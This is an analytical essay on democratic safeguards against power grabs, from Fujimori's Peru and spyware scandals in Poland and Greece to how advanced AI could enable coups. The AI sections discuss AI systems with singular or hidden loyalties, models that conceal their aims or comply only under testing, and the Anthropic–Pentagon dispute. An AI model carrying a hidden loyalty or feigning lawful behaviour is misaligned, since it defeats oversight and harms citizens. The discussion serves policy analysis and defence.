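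Exposure alone does not always bring down a government. In Ukraine in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate an election. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak after slow economic growth and an election that many Peruvians thought he had rigged. Film of a bribe is also harder to deny than an allegation in a newspaper.

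### German radio before and after January 1933

Montesinos had to bribe television owners one at a time, but Hitler gained control of German radio when he became chancellor because earlier governments had already put broadcasting under the state. Researchers therefore had an unusual opportunity to observe the same network being used first against the Nazi party and then for it.

Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and bad radio reception. They predicted signal strength in each place from the power and position of the transmitters and the terrain between. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading, because people who bought radios differed from others in income and politics. Radio carried little political news before 1929, so the researchers could use earlier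 elections to check whether places with good reception already voted differently.

From 1929, radio news favoured the Weimar government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. By the election of 5 March 1933, after only five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts, access to radio was raising the Nazi vote.

Hostile radio slowed the Nazi party's rise but did not stop it. The party's share of the national vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930. Between November 1932 and March 1933 it rose by about 11 points, from 33.1 to 43.9 per cent, but the arrests and street violence after the Reichstag fire contributed to that gain as well as radio. Only about a quarter of households had a radio, so if broadcasts won over one in ten listeners, for example, they would have added about 2.5 points nationally.

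The effect of propaganda also depended on its audience. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio later increased anti-Semitic acts in places with a history of anti-Semitism but reduced them where such prejudice had been rare. The party's monopoly over broadcasting silenced opponents when they most needed to reach one another, even though it did not let the party persuade everyone.

### Pegasus in Poland

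Spyware is closer to Montesinos's wiretaps. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can copy the messages and files on a phone and turn on its camera and microphone without the owner's knowledge. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought it in 2017, while the Law and Justice party governed. Prosecutors accuse former ministers of paying for it from a fund meant for victims of crime.

Adam Bodnar, a former Polish justice minister, put the number of people targeted with Pegasus spyware at 578, according to HotNews' *Foști șefi ai serviciilor secrete poloneze, puși sub acuzare*. 444's *Lengyelországban volt titkosszolgálati vezetők ellen emeltek vádat a Pegasus kémszoftver bevetése miatt* (2026) reports that they included opposition politicians, journalists and a prosecutor who had defended the independence of the courts. The most serious case for elections was that of Krzysztof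 Brejza, who ran Civic Platform's campaign in 2019. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that his phone had been hacked 33 times that year. During the campaign, state television broadcast messages taken from the phone, combining the government's covert surveillance with its control of broadcasting.

Law and Justice says courts approved the surveillance and the targets were legitimate suspects (Notes From Poland, *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware*, 2026). Magdalena Sroka, who chaired the later parliamentary inquiry, says officials misled the courts (UA.News, *Polish Sejm commission to refer 11 people to prosecutors*). If she is right, the judges' approval offered little protection, because a judge who hears only from the government can't easily tell an ordinary wiretap from a tool that copies everything on a phone.

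The surveillance became public in December 2021, when Citizen Lab reported traces of Pegasus on the phones of Brejza and two other critics of the government. The Senate, which the opposition controlled, opened an inquiry in January 2022 but could not compel witnesses to testify. State auditors supplied evidence of how the government had paid for the software. The Sejm began an inquiry with stronger powers only after Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023. In September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, still under judges chosen by Law and Justice, ruled the Sejm inquiry unconstitutional. The inquiry continued anyway, and the police brought in Piotr Pogonowski, a former head of domestic intelligence, after he failed to appear three times.

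In February 2026 prosecutors charged Pogonowski and a former head of military counterintelligence with approving the use of Pegasus without the required security accreditation. Both deny wrongdoing. The Sejm debated the inquiry's final report on 1 December 2026. By then 44 people had official victim status and nine were suspects (Monroy, 2026, *Pegasus scandal in Poland*). The inquiry has sent prosecutors 11 notices of suspected crimes. Former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, one of the politicians it holds responsible, fled to Hungary and then to the United States.

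The 44 victims make up less than a tenth of the 578 targets in Bodnar's count. Either most of the surveillance was aimed at real suspects, as Law and Justice maintains, or prosecutors have yet to examine many of the cases. Prime Minister Donald Tusk calls the former government an organised criminal group, but he is hardly neutral, since he says its services spied on him and his family. His justice minister is also the acting prosecutor general.

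The government that used Pegasus did not fully control it. Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that, according to prosecutors, NSO alone controlled the server that infected phones, and the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. Monroy adds that the company could access the data collected in Poland, though officials have not said whether it did. Spying on the opposition therefore gave a foreign company potential access to Polish politicians' private messages.

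### Predator in Greece

In Greece, nobody has established which official, if any, ordered the use of Predator, spyware from the surveillance company Intellexa. In March 2022 the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis revealed that Predator had infected his phone. A few months later, technicians at the European Parliament found an attempt to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of that parliament who led the Greek opposition party PASOK. The national intelligence service, which reported to the prime minister's office, had also placed both men under conventional wiretaps with a prosecutor's approval.

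The centre-right government said the wiretap on Androulakis was legal but wrong, and denied buying or using Predator. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their posts. A parliamentary inquiry ended without agreement between the parties. In January 2023 the independent authority that protects private communications identified a minister and senior officers among the people the service had wiretapped, although the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor had advised that the authority had no right to make such checks. The government survived a confidence vote by 156 to 143 and won re-election that June with about 41 per cent of the vote.

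In 2024 the Supreme Court prosecutor's office shelved the case against the intelligence service and sent only four people linked to the spyware companies to trial, on minor charges. A court convicted all four on 26 February 2026. The Straits Times' *Greek court finds four guilty of prying on private data* reports that each was sentenced to 126 years and eight months but could serve at most eight years, and that the sentences depend on an appeal. The prosecutor counted at least 87 identifiable victims, according to Dnews' *Athens Court Hands First Convictions in Greece’s Predator Spyware Scandal*, and the court asked for further investigation of possible espionage.

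Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, denies the charges and says he will not be a scapegoat. The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling* reports him saying that companies sell such technology only to governments. If that is true of Predator in Greece, the government's denial is hard to accept unless a foreign state was the customer. Anadolu Ajansı's *Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası* reports that in July 2026 the victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, said Dilian had told an Israeli court that he sold the software to Greek state bodies. Kesses has asked the Supreme Court to reopen the shelved case, according to Κοντοπούλου (2026), *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο*.

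In Poland, where the government changed, former officials have faced charges. In Greece, where voters kept the government in office, only people from private companies have stood trial. Two cases cannot prove that the change of government made the difference, and the evidence against Polish officials may be stronger. But a government has little reason to help prosecutors examine its own secret services, so voting it out may be the only way to get access to their files.

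### Facial recognition in China

Unlike spyware, which is used on selected people, facial recognition can help police identify anyone in a crowd. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure whether facial recognition reduces protest. They matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest.

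Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. The technology's effect on protest is hard to measure because the places that buy the most also have the most protest, so they used variation in the weather. Protests are more common in good weather, but this pattern was weaker in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won these contracts also produced about 50% more software products over the following two years, so government spending on suppressing protest helped to pay for further innovation.

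The measure of protest is the weakest part of the study. Local officials who buy cameras may also censor the news more, so a drop in reports could be mistaken for a drop in protests. The data are also old and cover facial recognition systems, which are much narrower than current AI. With those systems, officers still had to decide whom to arrest and go out to find them.

Later evidence suggests that surveillance has limits as a deterrent. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras. Police traced some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor counted 27 per cent more acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. These totals cannot show how many protests there would have been without surveillance. *Exporting the Surveillance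 State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition technology from China, especially in years of unrest.

China had no competitive national elections, so the study is better evidence of how a ruling party keeps power than of how a faction captures a democracy.

### Secrecy, staff and outsiders

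Montesinos's operation relied on secrecy but involved about 1,600 people. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 80 per cent. With 20 people it would be 2 per cent. Spyware needs far fewer accomplices than a network of bribes, so there are far fewer insiders who might talk.

In Poland and Greece, however, the first proof came from the targets' phones rather than from insiders. The technicians who examined the phones worked in Toronto and at the European Parliament, beyond the reach of either government. If the only qualified technicians had worked for the national intelligence services, both operations might have stayed secret.

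Radio and facial recognition did not depend on secrecy, since broadcasts need an audience and cameras deter people best when everyone knows about them. Exposure therefore does little to stop either, and opponents need some power to take these tools away from the government or an independent channel of their own. Germans had no such channel on the air in March 1933, while Peruvians had a small one, which was enough once an insider had supplied the film and the government was already in trouble.

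## What advanced AI would change for each safeguard

Montesinos's operation involved about 1,600 people, and one of them took the film that ended it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed other people to work as soldiers, as civil servants and in the economy. This need spreads power through society, even against the ruler's wishes. AI that could do all this work would let a ruler replace these people.

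Leaders are also limited by what their helpers will agree to do. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson points out that an elected leader who is removing checks must give supporters a cause or a plausible justification, and so cannot grab power too openly. Davidson expects AI to make takeovers by sitting leaders more likely.

Replacing people with AI would also make refusals less independent. In the earlier example, an unlawful order that needed 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of refusing, had a 13 per cent chance of success. Suppose 100 copies of one AI system do those jobs, and the system also has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If every copy makes the same decision, the order succeeds 98 per cent of the time. But if developers have trained the system to refuse 98 per cent of unlawful orders, the order succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, and the leader cannot look for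 a more willing copy. The outcome then depends largely on whose instructions the system prioritises.

### Singular loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution it serves. Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, since public scrutiny would push governments towards systems that follow the law. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and a war or pandemic could rush such systems into use. The law can also be unclear, and developers might train a military system to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. The system might then carry out an illegal order.

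An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is a senior executive at an AI company, who could order the company's AI systems to build the same loyalty into their successors. Armies and ministries might later buy those successors without knowing about the loyalty. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

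Exclusive access means a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan political strategy, break into computers or design weapons, even if no government had put AI in charge of anything. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading companies, and it expects the leader's advantage to widen as AI speeds up AI research. Inside a company, rules that keep employees from using an AI's dangerous abilities might not bind the chief executive.

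| Risk factor | What the AI must be able to do | Where it must be in use | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Replace soldiers or officials | Army or government | Leaders obtain systems that put them above the law |
| Hidden loyalty | Replace soldiers or officials and deceive testers | Army or government | Auditors lack the skill or access to detect it |
| Exclusive access | Outperform top experts in fields such as strategy or hacking | Only among those who control it | Rivals fall far behind |

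All three dangers depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report appeared. AI has since come closer to that level in some fields, including mathematics and cryptography. But no established democracy has replaced its army or civil service with AI, so the dangers of singular and hidden loyalty seem more distant than the danger of exclusive access.

### Legislatures and courts

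A legislature can restrain an executive that needs new laws, but AI could reduce that need. Forethought notes that governments hold many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use these powers fully, or selectively against opponents. AI could also find more unused provisions like the section of trade law that President Trump turned to when the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs.

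AI could help legislators investigate. If a committee obtained 500,000 documents, ten staff members each reviewing 200 a day would need 250 working days. An AI system might sort the documents in hours and leave the staff a few hundred to check. However, a legal fight, not slow reading, caused the long delay in Donald McGahn's testimony, and AI cannot read records that the executive refuses to hand over. It also does not give a majority any reason to investigate its own president.

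An AI system that managed releases from detention would carry out a judge's order only if it ranked that order above a minister's instructions. A well-designed system could obey courts better than the present staff do. When the immigration agency violated court orders in Minnesota, government lawyers blamed an overwhelming caseload, an excuse they would lose if software acted on each order immediately.

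Cheaper legal help could also matter, especially now that the Supreme Court has made it harder for one lawsuit to suspend a policy nationwide. A detainee without a lawyer might use AI to draft a sound petition before the government moved them to another state. But a judge would still have to decide each petition. If AI multiplied cases tenfold and the number of judges stayed the same, urgent cases could wait longer.

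*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AI drafts and interprets more of the law, people may find it too complex to deal with directly. Citizens would then need AI to defend their rights, and those with weaker systems would be at a disadvantage. If judges all used one company's AI for research, whoever controlled that system could influence many courts without appointing any judges.

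### Elections and the AI advertising of 2026

Forethought's main concern about elections is campaigning. A leader with exclusive access to very capable AI might win large majorities through better strategy and persuasion, without tampering with ballots. A government could also replace electoral officials with AI systems that obey it.

AI could help the opposition check the vote count by reading tally sheets, like those Venezuelan volunteers scanned in 2024, and flagging differences from the official totals within minutes. But Maduro stayed in power despite such evidence, and getting it faster would have made little difference.

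The American midterms of 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such advertisements costing $137 million, and that only 27 per cent of them carried a label. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives a later total of at least $187 million, with more than 90 per cent of it supporting Republican candidates, many of whom lost.

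Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, lost after releasing one that showed his opponent promoting a "political delusion pill".

This result counts against the idea that a party can win an election by spending on synthetic video. It does not show that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done with ordinary ones. Democrats led the national House vote by 12 points, so a one-point gain from AI would have saved few Republican candidates. The election also did not test what happens when only one party has the tools, since both could buy much the same ones. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that voters will be unable to recognise AI advertisements by 2028.

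Cheap ad production can also help challengers. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, estimated that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, thinks AI could help candidates with small budgets get attention, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). He also warns that candidates may have to spend more time answering false claims.

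The AI industry also made conventional political donations. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. The industry was therefore not acting as a single faction, and its rival donors looked more like the competing interests Madison hoped a large republic would contain. Such donations depend on a company's wealth rather than on what its AI can do, so they are little evidence of the dangers Forethought describes.

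### Officials and armed forces

AI could change soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution more than any other safeguard. Davidson argues that American soldiers have this loyalty and expect it of each other, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them for a self-coup. Designers would choose the loyalties of robot soldiers. Davidson thinks current law might allow the military to program them to follow the president's orders as commander-in-chief. The Pentagon and Anthropic are already disputing who may restrict military uses of AI.

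Davidson points out that programming military systems to do nothing during a constitutional crisis could help a coup succeed. If 10 per cent of an automated army obeyed the plotters and the other 90 per cent stayed idle, nobody would stop them. In Seoul, hesitation protected the Assembly because the soldiers who hesitated were the ones Yoon had sent there. Hesitation in the rest of the army would not have helped if a small, fully obedient unit had cleared the chamber.

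Coup plotters could exploit AI even if soldiers remained human because, as Singh found, officers try to join the side they expect others to join. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly consult the same AI adviser. Whoever secretly controlled that adviser could tell all of them at once that the coup had already won.

An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would have some advantages over a general, because it would have no promotion to lose and no family to harass, unlike the air force commander whom Brazil's plotters pressured. But someone who controlled an AI workforce might change all its instructions in one update, whereas Chávez had to dismiss thousands of people to remove his opponents from Venezuela's oil company.

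Training AI to obey the law would also do little against an incremental takeover. Like Germany's civil servants, a law-abiding system would probably have refused to work for Kapp in 1920 but served Hitler in 1933. To refuse Hitler, it would have had to reject the Enabling Act on the ground that Göring could not lawfully count absent members as present. Forethought asks what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and recognises that people may not trust a machine to decide.

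### When governments need their citizens less

AI could also weaken these safeguards without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the deliberate ways people influence a state, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state needs their work. Governments have had reasons to educate people and extend political rights because they depended on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. If AI did most of this work, those reasons would weaken. People might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring or restricting them.

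Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers need little from taxpayers and can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from citizens' work. Banning the opposition is worth 10 to its leaders but would provoke strikes and emigration that cut the 80 by a quarter, a loss of 20, so they leave the opposition alone. If taxes on AI companies later supply 70 of the 100, the same unrest would cost only a quarter of the remaining 30, or 7.5, and the ban becomes worthwhile.

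Svolik's finding that takeovers by elected leaders are more common in new democracies rich in natural resources fits this argument. Norway fits it less well, because it earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the state's sources of revenue. Retired people also fit the argument poorly, since they do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because working people, including soldiers and officials, uphold the result.

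Citizens may resist before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of AI taking away citizens' influence include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that slows it. He argues that people who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise, and that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. Strikes and mass protests work while a government still needs workers and human police, so the resistance Jedlička expects would have to come before citizens lost the influence that Kulveit and colleagues think AI would take away.

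Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can hand work to AI and keep meaningful control as long as they can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and change the arrangement. This test resembles the one for capture of the state. A ministry that runs on AI is still under democratic control if the next government can switch suppliers or rehire staff, but it may have escaped that control if nobody else knows how to run it.

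### Rivals and the weaknesses in cryptography

Exclusive access is dangerous only if nobody else has comparable AI. Forethought itself says that if everyone had these abilities, different groups could keep one another in check. The world has several leading AI companies, in more than one country.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, because it would bring a decisive military advantage. They reply that the few Americans who controlled it would gain the same advantage over the rest of the country. But they also argue that one state could gain this advantage only through an extremely rapid leap in AI. If progress were gradual, rivals would probably keep pace and might steal the leader's models.

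Rivalry between countries protects their independence more than it protects their citizens. A Chinese AI company that matched an American one would not help Congress resist a president. Rival companies within one country offer more protection, unless the government merges them into a single project or an executive gains control of them all.

A discovery in 2026 gave some evidence about exclusive access. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Britain's cyber security agency called the discovery new and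 "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

Two AI companies separately discovered weaknesses in systems that almost everyone relies on, so neither had a monopoly on the ability to find them. For a time, however, only a small number of people knew about the weaknesses. Some other companies then learned of them, and Gongora, in *Digital security*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed. Both AI companies chose to warn the government, but a company with worse intentions might not. Nothing public suggests that anyone has used the weaknesses to gain power.

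Telling the government first gives defenders time to prepare, but it also informs the executive before its domestic opponents can protect themselves. That risk may be acceptable in most democracies. It would have been much larger in Fujimori's Peru, where the intelligence chief was already tapping phones.

The National Security Agency, which handles American codebreaking and communications security, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research on cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they appear to be continuing. The companies' independence from the government makes it harder for a president to monopolise such discoveries, but it also leaves important decisions to unelected executives.

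### Slow institutions and unreliable systems

Governments adopt new technology slowly, which should delay any takeover that relies on AI soldiers or officials and give courts and legislatures time to notice and object. But governments also adopt defences slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Britain's target is 2031 for its most important services and 2035 for the whole change, although about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI, because the group could use it long before most ministries did.

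Unreliable AI would make a takeover risky for the people attempting it. Suppose a plan depends on 50 tasks and the AI completes each correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, it succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. A leader who faces prison for failing might not try. But at 99.9 per cent reliability the plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so a fairly small technical improvement could remove this protection. Plotters could also improve their odds by correcting some errors along the way.

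Forethought adds that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously disobedient. A system that only seemed obedient would not deter them. They might succeed at first and then lose power to the AI, but that would not return power to the people they had overthrown.

### How quickly free models catch up

Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an "open-weight" AI model. If these models stay close to the best closed ones, a government or company will find it hard to deny comparable AI to its opponents. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of researcher Sebastian Raschka's measurements on 3 December 2026, gives a score of 337 to the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 368 to the best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached 337 about three months earlier.

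Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

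An overall score can also hide a larger gap in the abilities most useful for seizing power or resisting it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came close to the best closed models on popular tests but lagged far behind them on a British test of cyber abilities. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as those that found the weaknesses in cryptography.

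How much a three-month gap matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a three-month lead lets the leader handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. The current gap is therefore reassuring about present models, but much less so about a period of very rapid progress, when Forethought expects exclusive access to be most dangerous.

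Many people who can download the largest open-weight models cannot run them. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. A national newspaper or a large political party could rent that much computing power, but most citizens and small campaign groups could not. Smaller models need far less equipment but are less capable.

Open-weight models have already helped one defender against a cyberattack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first tried closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Attackers can use open-weight models too.

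A government can also cut people off from a closed model. In June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop supplying Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone, including Americans. An opposition party that relied on one company's AI could lose access the same way in the last week of a campaign, unless it had an open-weight model ready on machines the government did not control.

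## Proposals to divide control over AI

An open-weight model can protect an opposition party from losing access to AI, but it does not stop an army's or ministry's AI from obeying the wrong person. Most proposals for that problem follow Madison in giving several people the power to refuse, inspect or block. They work only if the leader they restrain cannot easily take that power away.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

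O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should follow instructions only within the law. They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen". Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents and require developers to build agents that obey core constitutional and criminal law. The usual alternative, suing people afterwards for what their AI did, works badly against a government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

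An AI system that follows the law would refuse the most blatant illegal orders, such as falsifying a vote count. The developer initially controls this check because it trains the model, but a president who controlled the finished model could have it retrained to remove the refusals. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive government power. That proof would be more reliable if the testers did not answer to the president and repeated the tests after every update. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that training can make obedience last, since a system might comply during tests and break the law once supervision weakens.

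Developers also publish rules for their own models. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and whether they act openly. It must never help a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, however good the argument. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode civic participation.

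Rules about legitimacy might lead a model to refuse some lawful steps in an incremental takeover that a model required only to obey the law would carry out. They also leave more to the judgement of the company that wrote them. Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, which covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones.

### Who decides what is lawful?

Officials often disagree about the law, and an AI system needs some way to choose between them. Forethought considers three:

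- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The authors would then have great power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could predict how a court would rule and obey the prediction. Anyone who captured the court would then control the machines as well. Human soldiers would probably ignore judges who awarded themselves the powers of the president and the legislature, but a fully deferential system would not.
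- It could interpret the text for itself, and might then act on a loophole that no one had foreseen.

Forethought finds dangers in all three. It most firmly recommends testing systems on a huge range of strange and disputed cases before anyone relies on them.

Precise procedural rules would make some of these cases easier. For example, South Korea could design military AI to withdraw from the Assembly once 151 members had voted to lift martial law. The system would not need to judge whether the president's emergency was real. But no simple rule would have settled Poland's dispute over who was a judge.

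### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one product could not compromise the whole force. Suppose each developer's system has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. An army that relies on one developer then has a 5 per cent chance of being entirely compromised. If three developers each equip a third of the army, the chance that at least two of their systems are compromised is about 0.7 per cent.

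That is a large improvement if plotters need most of the army. If a third is enough because the rest would stay idle, the plot needs only one compromised supplier. The chance of that is about 14 per cent, so dividing the contract would nearly triple the risk. Several suppliers therefore protect a country only if the loyal systems would act against the disloyal ones. The suppliers must also be independent, since three robot makers that all use one company's model share its weaknesses.

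Forethought also wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officers could each command a small group of machines, or large groups could need approval from several officials before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Suppose five officials vote on each order, and each would approve an unlawful order 30 per cent of the time and a lawful one 95 per cent of the time. If their decisions are independent and all five must agree, an unlawful order passes 0.2 per cent of the time, but a lawful one fails 23 per cent of the time, too often for an army to accept. If four of the five are enough, unlawful orders pass 3 per cent of the time and lawful ones 98 per cent.

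The protection disappears if the president can appoint five loyalists. A legislature could make this harder by fixing the officials' terms or choosing some of them itself, though in the United States recent rulings on dismissal make fixed terms hard to defend. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then still handle domestic unrest, and they can hesitate, as those in Seoul did.

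### Legislatures, courts and a national project

A legislature can enforce such rules only if somebody working for it can tell whether the executive has broken them. Forethought proposes building technical expertise in the legislature and briefing members of every major party on the most powerful systems. A hostile majority could end both. The US Congress had its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. Guaranteed access for the minority party would help most when one party controls both the executive and the legislature. Judges need independent experts too, or they will depend on the government's description of the software it uses, as Polish judges apparently did with the Pegasus spyware.

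Forethought advises against merging the leading AI companies into one national project unless other dangers require it. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to audit it with, and a hidden loyalty in its models could spread to every ministry. Supporters of a single project can answer that it would end a dangerous race, spend more on safety and guard its models better against foreign spies. If a government goes ahead, Forethought wants several organisations to sell access to the models, and wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

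A president might gain much of the same control without a merger. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make the company supply AI without its restrictions.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using a version of Claude built for government since March 2025. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

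Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against new kinds of surveillance, which can be lawful simply because no legislator foresaw them.

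Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

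Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also wrote that the company had sought a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to their two limits. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a recent operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

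### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin also cited an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

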